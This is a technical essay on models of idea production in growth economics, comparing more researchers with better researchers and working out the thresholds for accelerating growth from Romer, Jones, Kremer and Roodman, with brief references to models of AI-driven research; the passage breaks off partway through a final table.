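# Researcher quality versus researcher numbers in models of idea production

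## The idea production function and its exponents

In growth economics, an idea is anything that lets people get more output from the same labour and materials, such as a chemical process, a chip design or a better way to route deliveries. Idea-based growth models, which spread through economics in the early 1990s, treat new ideas as the output of research, which takes up people's time. Under some conditions, growth in these models accelerates without limit, because new ideas increase research effort and the greater effort produces ideas faster. In the past, this increase in effort came from population growth. Research effort also rises when each researcher becomes more capable, but it is not obvious that this has the same effect as adding people. The comparison starts with the idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and existing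 technology.

### Why the number of researchers matters

Most goods are rival, which means that while one person is using a tractor, nobody else can use it. Ideas are nonrival, and Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built his theory of growth on that difference. He compares a product design with the ability to add. A person's ability to add is tied to their body, which cannot be in two places at once. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and the skill is lost when its owner dies. A design outlives its designer, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

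Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. To double output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If it had also doubled the engineering time and designed a 30-megabyte drive as a result, the two factories would produce 6 million megabytes a year, three times the original output from twice the inputs.

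A larger number of researchers can raise income per person by producing a larger total stock of ideas, because everyone can use every idea. If the population and the number of designs both double, each person has twice as many designs to use and is richer. Doubling the number of tractors along with the population would not make people richer, because each person would have the same number of tractors as before.

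### The equation

The idea production function is

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the rate at which technology improves. A is the technology level, the stock of useful ideas, which economists measure by the productivity it allows. R is research input, the total research effort. For now, R can be a simple count of researchers, although it will later have to include their quality. δ is a constant that sets the scale.

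Since growth is usually a matter of percentages, it helps to divide both sides by A. Writing g for the proportional growth rate of technology:

g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

λ is the parallelization exponent: a 1% rise in research input raises the rate of progress by λ%. If λ is 1, ten teams make ten times the progress of one. If λ is below 1 they make less, for instance because teams working at the same time duplicate each other's findings. With λ = 0.75, a hundredfold increase in research effort speeds progress up about 32-fold.

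β is the difficulty exponent. If β is 0, a fixed research team produces the same percentage improvement every year, however far technology has already come. If β is 1, the team produces the same absolute improvement every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. Above 1, even the absolute improvement shrinks. With β = 2.4, each doubling of technology cuts the percentage growth that a fixed team can achieve by a factor of 5.3.

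Many papers write φ for the exponent on A, so their φ is 1 − β. For example, β = 0 corresponds to φ = 1, and β = 2.4 corresponds to φ = −1.4.

### Growth from a constant workforce, and growth that needs a rising one

Romer's version sets λ = 1 and β = 0. The growth rate is then δ times research input, so a constant research workforce keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever. Romer acknowledged that this result depends on β being 0, writing that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model." He set β to 0 partly because it made the algebra tractable and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out.

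Romer's research input was human capital, measured in years of education and training, rather than headcount. He concluded that a large population is not enough to generate growth. So the literature had a quality-weighted measure of researchers from the start, though Romer held the total stock of human capital fixed.

If β = 0, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate, and if the research workforce grows exponentially, so does the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized economies contradicts this. He proposed a modified version of Romer's model in which β is positive, in the notation used here, and long-run growth depends on population growth.

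Economists call this result semi-endogenous growth. It is endogenous because research inside the model produces the ideas, but only "semi" because progress keeps its pace only while research input keeps growing. In *Growth*, a short review of the competing models, Jones (1998) points out that a policy of moving a larger share of the workforce into research raises the level of income and speeds growth for a while, but does not change the long-run growth rate.

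### Deriving long-run growth

The long-run growth rate follows from asking when g can stay constant. In the equation for g, rising research input pushes the growth rate up by λ times the growth rate of R (call that g_R), while advancing technology pushes it down by β times g. The two cancel when λ g_R = β g, so

g = λ g_R / β

The economy also tends to return to this rate. If technology grows faster, ideas become harder to find too quickly for growth in the research workforce to offset, and technology growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, growth in the workforce more than offsets the rising difficulty, and technology growth picks up.

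*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. With research input growing at 4% a year, technology grows at 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. Both exponents come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The 4% is rounded from that study's figure of 4.3% for average annual growth in research effort between 1930 and 2015.

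The λ of 0.75 is an assumption, and the estimate of β depends on it. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1 assuming λ = 1 and at 2.4 assuming λ = 0.75, because with the lower λ some of the fall in output per researcher is attributed to crowding rather than to ideas becoming harder to find. The ratio λ/β barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.31. This is expected, because a long period of steady growth shows how fast technology grows relative to research input, which depends only on the ratio.

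The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. For the economy as a whole, r is 0.31, so cumulative research input must double a little more than three times for technology to double once.

Suppose research input doubles overnight and then goes back to growing at 4% a year. With λ = 0.75, technology growth jumps from 1.25% to about 2.1%, then gradually falls back because the faster progress makes further ideas harder to find. Growth is down to about 1.6% after 23 years and keeps falling towards 1.25%. The level of technology ends up about 24% higher than it would otherwise have been (2 to the power 0.31). In Romer's version, the same doubling would have permanently doubled the growth rate. A one-off improvement in researcher quality that counted as a doubling of R would have exactly the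 same effects as this doubling of research input.

Sustained acceleration takes far more research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate how much it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Research input would immediately have to jump by a factor of about 21.5 (10 to the power 1/0.75) to make progress ten times faster, then grow 40% a year instead of 4% to maintain that pace. By the end of the decade, it would be about 620 times its starting level.

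A calculation like this assumes that λ stays at 0.75 far outside the observed range. In a footnote crediting the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative in which progress rises with the logarithm of research input. Under this alternative, a ten-million-fold increase in research raises technology growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, or about 13-fold. With a constant λ of 0.75, growth would rise nearly 180,000-fold, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The two versions give similar results near today's level of research, so historical data do little to show which one to extrapolate.

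### Measuring how much harder ideas have become

The best-known evidence for a positive β comes from Bloom and colleagues. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If β were 0 and λ were 1, this ratio would be constant. Across industries, individual products and firms, they found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply.

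Their most famous case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. The doublings continued, but by the time of the study each one took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips had fallen by the same factor. How much of that fall difficulty explains again depends on λ. If λ is 1, difficulty explains all of it. If λ is 0.75, crowding explains a factor of about 2 and difficulty the remaining factor of about 9.

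The chip figures also allow a rough estimate of β for a single technology. Density doubling every two years over four decades makes about twenty doublings. If λ is 1, research requirements rose 18-fold over that period, which gives a β of about 0.2, far below the 3.1 for the whole economy. The estimate is low because density rose about a millionfold, far more than the productivity of the whole economy over the same decades, so it doesn't show that chip research was easy. The value of β depends on what one counts as technology, and an exponent estimated in one field may not hold in another.

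*Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young, 1998) presents one of the first in a rival family of endogenous growth models, in which growth does not depend on a rising number of researchers. In these models the number of products rises in proportion to population, so the number of researchers per product stays constant and each product keeps improving at a constant rate. Jones objects that this works only if the proportion is exact and β is 0 within each product line. The second condition fits poorly with the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found for individual products.

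### When technology enlarges the research effort

So far research input has grown for reasons outside the equation. Now suppose that technology itself increases the number of researchers, as it once did by feeding a larger population. Let a 1% rise in technology bring ν% more researchers, and hold their quality fixed for the moment. Economists would call ν an elasticity; here it is the headcount feedback. Research input is then proportional to A^ν, and substituting that into the equation for g gives

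g = C A^(λν − β)

where C is a constant. Everything now turns on whether λν is smaller or larger than β, that is, on whether the extra researchers outweigh the extra difficulty. The table starts technology growth at 1.25% a year and follows it for three values of the difference.

| λν − β | Growth after 40 years | After 60 years | After 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.83% | 0.71% | 0.63% |
| 0 | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
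| +1 | 2.5% | 5% | infinite |

When λν is below β, growth fades. Technology never stops improving, but each round of improvement adds too few researchers to offset the added difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful commercial plain-paper copier, released in 1959. It saved time for researchers, including the Xerox researchers working on the next copier, so it technically started a feedback loop in photocopier research, but the loop faded almost at once.

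When λν equals β, the model produces steady exponential growth without any exogenous driver. This requires the exponents to satisfy the equality exactly, just as Romer's model requires β to be exactly 0.

When λν is above β, growth is hyperbolic. In the bottom row of the table, the growth rate is proportional to the technology level, so each time technology doubles, the growth rate doubles and the next doubling takes half as long. The first doubling takes 40 years, the second 20, the third 10, and so on. These times add up to 80 years, at which point the equation gives an infinite A. Something the equation leaves out would have to slow growth before then, but growth could still become very fast first.

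With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, the threshold for ν is 2.4/0.75 = 3.2, the reciprocal of r. Acceleration therefore requires a 1% improvement in technology to bring more than 3.2% more researchers. If research input rises only one for one with technology (ν = 1), acceleration requires r to be above 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse give nearly the same condition for AI systems that improve AI software. Doubling the inputs has to at least double the outputs, and this has to continue over many doublings.

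A feedback too weak to cross the threshold still matters if research input is also growing for outside reasons. Let that outside growth be n. Research input then grows at n + νg, and long-run technology growth becomes

g = λn / (β − λν)

With n at 4% and ν at 1, growth is about 1.8% a year, compared with 1.25% without the feedback. As λν approaches β, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the long-run growth rate rises without bound.

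## How population growth produced accelerating growth

For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer people. When farmers learned to grow more food on the same land, more of their children survived, and the population grew until it consumed the extra food and average income was roughly back where it had started. But the larger population included more potential inventors, so the next improvement came sooner.

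Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modeled this loop and tested the model on a million years of population estimates. He combined Thomas Malthus's claim that the available technology limits population with the view of the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon that more people means more potential inventors.

### Deriving the headcount feedback

Suppose an economy produces its output Y from technology, people and land:

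Y = A L^a T^(1−a)

L is the population and T is the land area, which is fixed. The exponent a is below 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Dividing by L gives income per person:

Y/L = A (T/L)^(1−a)

Malthus's assumption is that population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. If the adjustment is fast, income stays at subsistence, and L must rise just enough to cancel any rise in A. Holding Y/L constant and solving for L gives

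L ∝ A^(1/(1−a))

The headcount feedback ν is therefore 1/(1−a), or one divided by land's share of output. Kremer puts that share at about a third, which he calls a generous estimate, since landlords in sharecropping contracts usually take less than half the crop and even very poor economies have some work outside farming. With a land share of a third, ν is 3, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people. Adding 1% more people to the same land lowers income per person by only about a third of 1%, so it takes 3% more people to use up a 1% improvement in technology.

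If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, research input is proportional to population, and the condition for acceleration, λν > β, becomes 3λ > β. Kremer's simplest version, like Romer's, has λ = 1 and β = 0, so it easily meets this condition. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to population, and population grows three times as fast as technology. Population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast. If technology improved at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to population, population would grow exponentially, and its growth rate would not depend on its size.

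### The population record

Kremer's estimates show growth rates rising enormously over time. The doubling times in the table follow from his growth rates.

| Period | Population growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | below 0.00073% | over 90,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | about 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | about 950 years |
| 1960s | 2.0% | about 34 years |

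He then regressed the growth rate in each of 37 periods on the population at the start of the period. Each additional billion people was associated with growth about 0.52 percentage points faster (standard error 0.026), and the intercept was indistinguishable from zero, as the model predicts. Three other sets of population estimates gave coefficients between 0.50 and 0.82.

The regression alone cannot show that a larger population caused the acceleration. Advances in technology might have sped up further advances, with population merely following. If population contributed nothing, β would have to be about −3 to match the data, which means each doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Kremer rules this out because technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, while its growth rate rose far less than eightfold.

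The regression also shows only that λ − β/3 is close to 1, so it does not identify λ and β separately. To separate them, Kremer uses growth rates in modern economies. With technology growing at 2% a year and population at 1%, λ/β must be 2. Together, these conditions give λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, which is far above the threshold. A λ above 1 means that each person invents more in a larger population, perhaps because people have more contact with one another and can specialize.

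The second condition is doubtful because it uses population growth as a proxy for growth in research effort. In the United States, research effort grew much faster than population. With the λ/β of 0.31 from Bloom and colleagues, a ν of 3 is slightly below the threshold of 3.2. A land share of a quarter would raise ν to 4, and growth would accelerate again. So whether the model predicts explosive growth depends on the exact land share and on whether exponents from the twentieth-century United States apply to early farmers.

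### Regions cut off by rising seas

A comparison between regions avoids some of these problems. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several regions and nearly ended contact between them. If larger populations generate more ideas, the regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have advanced further by the time Europeans reached the Americas. Kremer set the one free parameter of his simple model to match the Old World, then compared the model's predictions with population densities around 1500.

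| Region | Land (million km²) | Population | People per km² | Predicted density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 million | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars; Australia had hunter-gatherers; and Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were independent of initial population, the chance that the four regions still inhabited would rank in technology by land area would be 1 in 24.

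The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on four data points, and the regions differed in land quality and in when they became isolated. The predicted density for the Americas is also too low by a factor of six, and the fitted parameter is about six times the value from the population regression. Kremer attributes part of the mismatch to poor data and to treating the whole Old World as a single region. The comparison supports the claim that population matters, but it provides little evidence about the size of the exponents.

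### What Kremer assumes about each person

In his simplest model, Kremer assumes that each person's research productivity is constant. He relaxes this assumption because China and India had huge populations but, in modern times, low research output per person. If productivity instead rises with income, adding people increases the number of potential inventors but makes each one poorer and therefore less productive. With a land share of a third, adding people reduces total invention only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income.

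But the second effect disappears over the long run. Population grows in response to better technology rather than through a shock, so income per person stays at subsistence, and the part of productivity that depends on income stays constant too. Kremer's more general equation also lets output per researcher vary with population and existing technology, through λ and β. A Stone Age inventor does not become more capable as technology improves in any of these versions. Institutions can make productivity differ between places, but Kremer expects those differences to average out over long periods.

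### Other models of the same loop

Kremer adapted his model from one that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988. Lee drew on Ester Boserup's argument that people adopt new techniques when a growing population puts pressure on the old ones. Kremer objects that on this view rising incomes should have reduced the effort to innovate, whereas incomes and innovation rose together. Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that growth in Lee's equations can keep speeding up forever without reaching infinity at any finite date, while in Kremer's version it does reach infinity at a finite date.

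Roodman credits Jones with going furthest in calibrating a model of the transition to modern growth against historical data. Jones's 2001 simulation starts in 25,000 BC, and both fertility and technology respond to economic conditions. The number of new ideas per year rises by a factor of about 110,000 by the twentieth century. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, and the help that old ideas give to new ones accounts for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from a rise in the share of resources that goes to rewarding inventors, so better incentives explain more of the increase than population growth does, even in a model that includes the population loop.

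Roodman's own study uses gross world product, the total output of the world economy, because he considers it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population. In his model, the growth rate of output is proportional to output raised to a power B, plus depreciation and random shocks. Growth accelerates if B is above 0. For the period since 10,000 BC he estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. Projected forward, output in the model becomes infinite in a median year of 2047.

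One reason for the new model was a flaw in Kremer's statistics. A plague or famine in one decade changes growth in later decades, and Kremer's regressions don't account for this. When Roodman tested both methods on simulated histories, estimates from Kremer's method varied almost three times as much as those from his own, but their average error was small. The flaw therefore makes Kremer's results less precise but adds little bias.

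Roodman also shows how growth can accelerate while ideas become harder to find. In his illustrative model, people invest output in capital and skills as well as in supporting a larger population, and the only fixed input is natural resources, with a share of 0.1. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 10%, by the same logic that gave a ν of 3. Research in this model uses output rather than labour, so the comparable threshold is a β of 10. Roodman reworked the data of Bloom and colleagues to fit this setup and got a β of 4.0, well below the threshold.

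### How good are the ancient data?

Roodman took most of his early population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's atlas, which Kremer also used. For dates before AD 1, he multiplied them by incomes at or near an assumed subsistence level of $400 a year. His study is therefore not an independent check on the ancient data. Other published population series rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because their authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. Roodman adopts error bands of ±25% for 1700, ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC.

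Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He finds almost no evidence that growth was accelerating steadily before the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and thinks a one-off transition fits the data at least as well. He also thinks Kremer's model overstates how much innovation drove premodern growth.

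A modest error in the population estimate for AD 1 would be enough to erase the early acceleration. Kremer puts the world population that year at 170 million. If it was 255 million, growth slowed slightly, from an average of about 0.042% a year over the previous 10,000 years to about 0.034% over the following 1,500.

In a reply to the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show a trend. He argued that the better data after 1500 still show continuous acceleration, and that a model with several eras of steady growth needs more parameters to fit the same history. Roodman replied to Garfinkel that acceleration requires only that B be above 0, so rejecting Kremer's exact proportionality, a B of 1, does not rule it out. But he accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes. When he fitted his model to data through 1700, actual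 output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions, and growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

Despite all these doubts, it is clear that growth has been much faster in modern times than it was in ancient times. The evidence is weaker for a smooth law connecting the two rates, and for any precise estimate of how far the loop was above its threshold.

### The demographic transition

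The loop depended on population rising whenever income did. In Kremer's full model, the technological progress that the loop produces can eventually break this link. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, births can't keep pace and income rises above subsistence. At high incomes, people have fewer children, for instance because time spent raising them costs more in lost wages. Demographers call the shift to low birth and death rates the demographic transition.

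Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, recounts that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population data and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The date was evidently a joke, but the curve had fitted well until 1960. Population growth later departed from the curve, peaking at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then halving, as average fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

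The formula ν = 1/(1−a) holds only while income stays at subsistence. Once higher income stops raising population, ν falls to zero, and if higher income lowers population, ν is negative. In both cases, λν cannot exceed a positive β, and growth depends on other things that enlarge the research effort. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the demographic transition, combined with growth models in which research produces technology, can explain both the acceleration of growth over the past 10,000 years and the steady growth of the richest economies over the past 150.

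Steady growth is harder to explain by population alone. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at around 1.7%. Something other than population growth must have made up the difference, perhaps a rising share of the workforce going into research, or more capable researchers.

Kremer's loop leaves out researcher quality. It assumes that each person has the same chance of being "lucky or smart enough to invent something" in every generation, apart from the effects of income, population and existing knowledge. If research productivity does rise with income, the end of subsistence living weakened the feedback by stopping technology from increasing the population, but strengthened it by allowing technology to make each person a better inventor.

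## How researcher quality enters the equation

Better inventors can make up for slower population growth only if quality and headcount do similar work in the idea production function. So far R has been a count of researchers. Giving headcount L and quality q an exponent each turns the equation into

dA/dt = δ L^λ q^θ A^(1−β)

Here q is researcher quality, or how much one researcher contributes compared with a reference researcher. θ is the quality exponent: if every researcher becomes 1% better, the rate of progress rises by θ%. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

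g = δ L^λ q^θ A^(−β)

The simplest assumption is that researchers add up in efficiency units, so that one researcher of quality 2 counts as two researchers of quality 1. Research input is then R = qL, and θ equals λ. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) allows for a weaker effect by raising each researcher's human capital to a power before adding the researchers up. A power of 1 gives efficiency units. With a power of 0.5, doubling everyone's human capital has the same effect as adding 41% more researchers, and with a power of 0, human capital has no effect on research. The sum enters the equation with the exponent λ, so θ in the notation here is λ times Jones's power.

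How an improvement in researcher quality affects growth depends on where it comes from and whether it continues. The examples below use λ = θ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, as before.

### A one-off improvement

Suppose a reform of scientific training permanently raises every researcher's quality by a fixed factor. Growth jumps and then falls back, as it does after a one-off doubling of research input. In the long run it returns to λn/β, where n is the growth rate of headcount, because constant quality (q) contributes no growth, however high it is.

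*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) treats education this way. If each year of schooling raises a researcher's productivity by 5%, and researchers always get 20 years of it, each one is about 2.7 times as productive as someone with no schooling. Because that advantage is the same in every generation, it multiplies the level of technology by 2.7 to the power θ/β, an increase of about 36%, but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

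The return to the old growth rate can be slow. Jones calculates how long growth takes to fall halfway from 2% a year to a long-run rate of 1%. With β = 3, close to the estimate for the whole economy, it takes 14 years. With β = 0.2, the estimate for computer chips, it takes 203 years. A low β also makes the gain larger. If β is 0.2 and θ is 1, doubling the quality of researchers eventually makes technology 32 times better than it would have been.

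### Quality that grows at a steady outside rate

Now let quality improve by m% every year for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. This adds θm to the λn that rising headcount contributes, so long-run growth becomes

g = (λn + θm) / β

When research input is measured in efficiency units, long-run growth depends only on the sum n + m. It is 1.25% a year whether the research workforce grows by 4% a year at constant quality or stays the same size while its members improve by 4% a year.

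Jones argues that growth in the quality of researchers could replace growth in their number if quality grew exponentially. He considers education unlikely to supply such growth, since more schooling raises quality to a new level but doesn't keep it growing. He thinks exponential growth is natural for population, as long as resources last, because people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their number.

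How researcher quality enters the equation matters more as growth in headcount slows. According to Jones, research employment in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 and by 2.1% a year between 2003 and 2018. If research input is measured in efficiency units, quality would have to grow by an extra 1.3% a year to make up the difference. Over fifty years, that extra growth would nearly double what each researcher can do.

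If the number of researchers shrinks while their quality stays constant, technology approaches a fixed limit, for which Jones derives a formula. With the exponents used here, if growth starts at 1.25% a year and the workforce shrinks by 1% a year, technology never reaches twice its present level. Quality growth of 1% a year would remove this limit because research input would stay constant. Technology would then keep improving, though ever more slowly. Only quality growth above 1% would sustain a positive growth rate.

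### Quality that rises with technology

Technology might itself make researchers better, for instance through healthier childhoods or better teaching materials. Suppose a 1% rise in technology raises quality by ξ%, so that q = A^ξ. This ξ is the quality feedback, the counterpart of the headcount feedback ν. Since q enters the equation as q^θ, it becomes A^(θξ), and the growth rate is

g = δ L^λ A^(θξ − β)

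Quality no longer appears as a separate variable and only reduces the difficulty exponent from β to β − θξ. In papers that write φ for the exponent on existing technology, this raises φ by θξ, so existing knowledge does more to help researchers find new knowledge.

With headcount growing at n, long-run growth is now λn/(β − θξ). The table shows the result for headcount growth of 4% a year.

| Quality feedback ξ | Remaining difficulty β − θξ | Long-run growth per year |
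|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 1.25% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 20% |
| 3.2 or more | zero or negative | no steady rate |

A feedback of 1 raises growth to 1.8%, as the headcount feedback of 1 did earlier. The economy would approach the 20% growth rate in the fourth row very slowly. Starting from 1.25%, growth would take about 90 years to reach 10%.

### Quality that levels off

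If there is a limit to how good a researcher can get, feedback on quality cannot continue forever. Once quality reaches that limit, ξ falls to zero and the full difficulty exponent applies again.

A low limit on researcher quality can make even a very strong quality feedback unimportant. Suppose the workforce stays the same size, growth starts at 1.25% a year, and the quality feedback is 4, which is strong enough for growth to accelerate without adding researchers. If researchers can become at most ten times as good as they are now, they reach this limit after about 39 years, when technology has improved by 78% and growth has risen to only 1.8% a year. Growth then halves within 24 years and keeps falling. If the limit is a thousandfold instead, growth peaks at about 3.5%. Growth rises so little because most of the improvement in researchers offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

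*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that speed up AI research, calls accelerations that stop in this way "growth spurts". Its example of a low ceiling is a computer program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency. Programmers can at most double that efficiency, however good they become.

Growth can also stay steady for a long time while it depends on increases that must eventually stop. The share of their time people spend in education and the share of the workforce doing research both rose through most of the twentieth century, and neither can exceed 100%. Jones shows that while such shares are rising, growth can hold steady at a rate well above what the economy can sustain. He calls this a constant growth path, to distinguish it from a balanced growth path, which could continue forever. A century of steady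 growth is therefore weak evidence that the sources of that growth will last.

### When better researchers are equivalent to more researchers

In efficiency units the two are exactly equivalent. Because θ equals λ, the research terms combine:

L^λ q^θ = (qL)^λ

Doubling the quality of every researcher changes (qL)^λ to (2qL)^λ, and so does doubling the number of researchers. Because q and L appear nowhere else in the equation, technology grows at the same rate immediately after either change. If q and L then grow as they otherwise would have, technology also reaches the same level at every later date. The same equivalence holds when technology affects the number and quality of researchers. If headcount is proportional to A^ν and quality to A^ξ, research input is proportional to A^(ν+ξ), so the two feedbacks affect growth only through their sum, ν + ξ.

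In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) treat better researchers as equivalent to more researchers when they model AI research done entirely by AI systems. Better software might let the same computers run proportionally more AI systems, or it might make each system more capable. They treat research input as proportional to software quality either way, so both routes lead to the same condition for acceleration, λ > β. They call the assumption that the number of effective researchers increases linearly with capability gains "potentially questionable".

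The equivalence fails under any of four conditions.

The exponent on quality, θ, may differ from the exponent on headcount, λ. If θ is larger, doubling quality speeds up research more than doubling headcount does. This could happen if extra researchers duplicate each other's work but better ones do not. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a difference by counting effective AI researchers as the computing power available to run them multiplied by capability to a power γ, which need not be 1.

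Technology's effect on researcher numbers may be much stronger or weaker than its effect on researcher quality, even if doubling either one raises idea production by the same amount. In a Malthusian economy, for example, doubling technology multiplies the population by eight but doesn't necessarily make anyone better at inventing.

The number of researchers may also have more room to grow than their quality. Jones estimates that only one or two people in a thousand work as researchers, so the number could rise several hundredfold before the supply of people ran out. Schooling can raise quality by much less, because education has to fit within a lifetime.

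qL may be the wrong way to combine quality and numbers if researchers of different quality are imperfect substitutes. One exceptional researcher might solve some problems that no number of ordinary researchers could. Total quality would then be a poor measure of research input, because how quality is distributed among researchers would also matter.

### The full explosion threshold

With both feedbacks operating, and nothing else changing research input, the growth rate is

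g = C A^(λν + θξ − β)

where C is a constant. Growth accelerates without limit when the exponent is positive, that is, when

λν + θξ > β

This is a special case of a general rule that Cunningham and colleagues set out for any number of feedback loops. They trace every route by which a higher level of technology affects the rate of new discoveries. The strength of each route is the product of the elasticities along it. These strengths add up to the total response of dA/dt to A, and growth accelerates if the total is above 1. Here technology affects discovery directly (with strength 1 − β), through headcount (νλ), and through quality (ξθ). The threshold above is the condition that these three strengths sum to more than 1.

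Loops therefore add together, so two that are each too weak to cause acceleration can cause it together. With λ = θ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, the condition becomes ν + ξ > 3.2. A Malthusian economy with a land share of a third has a ν of 3, which is just too low. A quality feedback above 0.2 would be enough to meet the condition, which means a doubling of technology would have to make each person better at inventing by only a little over 15%.

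An even smaller feedback would be enough if the same ability also made people better farmers, because more food would support more people. With a land share of a third, a 1% rise in every worker's quality would also raise the population by 2%, and the required ξ would fall from 0.2 to about 0.07.

Because the exponents are modern ones, these numbers only illustrate how the feedbacks combine and are not estimates for the ancient world.

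Economies slightly below and slightly above the threshold would also both appear to grow steadily for a very long time. With ν = 3 and no quality feedback, the exponent λν + θξ − β is −0.15, and technology has to improve about a hundredfold before its growth rate halves. With ξ = 0.3, the exponent is +0.075, and technology has to improve about 10,000-fold before its growth rate doubles. Growth accelerates quickly only if the feedback is well above the threshold.

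Once the demographic transition has reduced ν to zero, the quality term ξ must exceed 3.2 on its own. At 1.25% growth a year, technology improves about 3.5-fold in a century, so a ξ of 3.2 would mean that each researcher became more than 50 times as good over the same period.

The required feedback also depends on θ. The table gives the value ξ must exceed, still with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4.

| Quality exponent θ | With ν = 3 | With ν = 1 | With ν = 0 |
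|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.75 (efficiency units) | 0.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.65 | 2.4 |

In the Malthusian column, the required feedback is small whatever the value of the exponent θ. When headcount no longer responds to technology, the required feedback varies by more than a factor of two depending on θ, but even in the most favourable row, researcher quality must grow 2.4 times as fast as technology.

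### Counting quality twice

All these calculations treat β as known. Economists infer it by comparing past growth in technology with past growth in research input, and they usually have no direct measure of researcher quality. If quality was rising unnoticed, the β they infer is too low.

During steady growth, λ times headcount growth plus θ times quality growth equals β times technology growth. Someone who observes only headcount will leave out the quality term and calculate

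estimated β = λ × (headcount growth) / (technology growth)

If quality rose with technology, as A^ξ, this estimate equals β − θξ. The estimate already includes the quality feedback, so a model that uses it and also adds θξ counts the same effect twice.

Jones counts scientists and engineers in France, West Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and sets the exponent on their human capital to zero, so quality does not affect the count. He considers this reasonable because employers have always required researchers to have a certain level of education, so a rise in the population's average education need not have changed researchers much. Between 1950 and 1993, American productivity grew by 1.46% a year and the number of researchers by 4.83%, a ratio of 0.30.

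Over the same period, rising education added 0.63% a year to the human capital of the average American worker. If researchers had improved at that rate too, research input would have grown by 5.46% a year and the ratio would be 0.27. So the error is small if researchers improved no faster than that, but the headcount data don't rule out a larger improvement.

Measuring research effort with spending data can still miss improvements in researcher quality. Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If researchers become twice as good and wages double as a result, spending on the same number of people also doubles, and measured effort does not change.

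The next table shows three histories that would all lead an economist to estimate β at 2.4. In each, headcount has grown by 4% a year and technology by 1.25%. The last two columns give the long-run growth rate that would follow if one condition changed.

| What happened to quality | True β | Growth if headcount growth falls to 2% | Growth if quality stops rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stayed constant | 2.4 | 0.63% | 1.25% |
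| It rose with technology (ξ = 1) | 3.15 | 0.63% | 0.95% |
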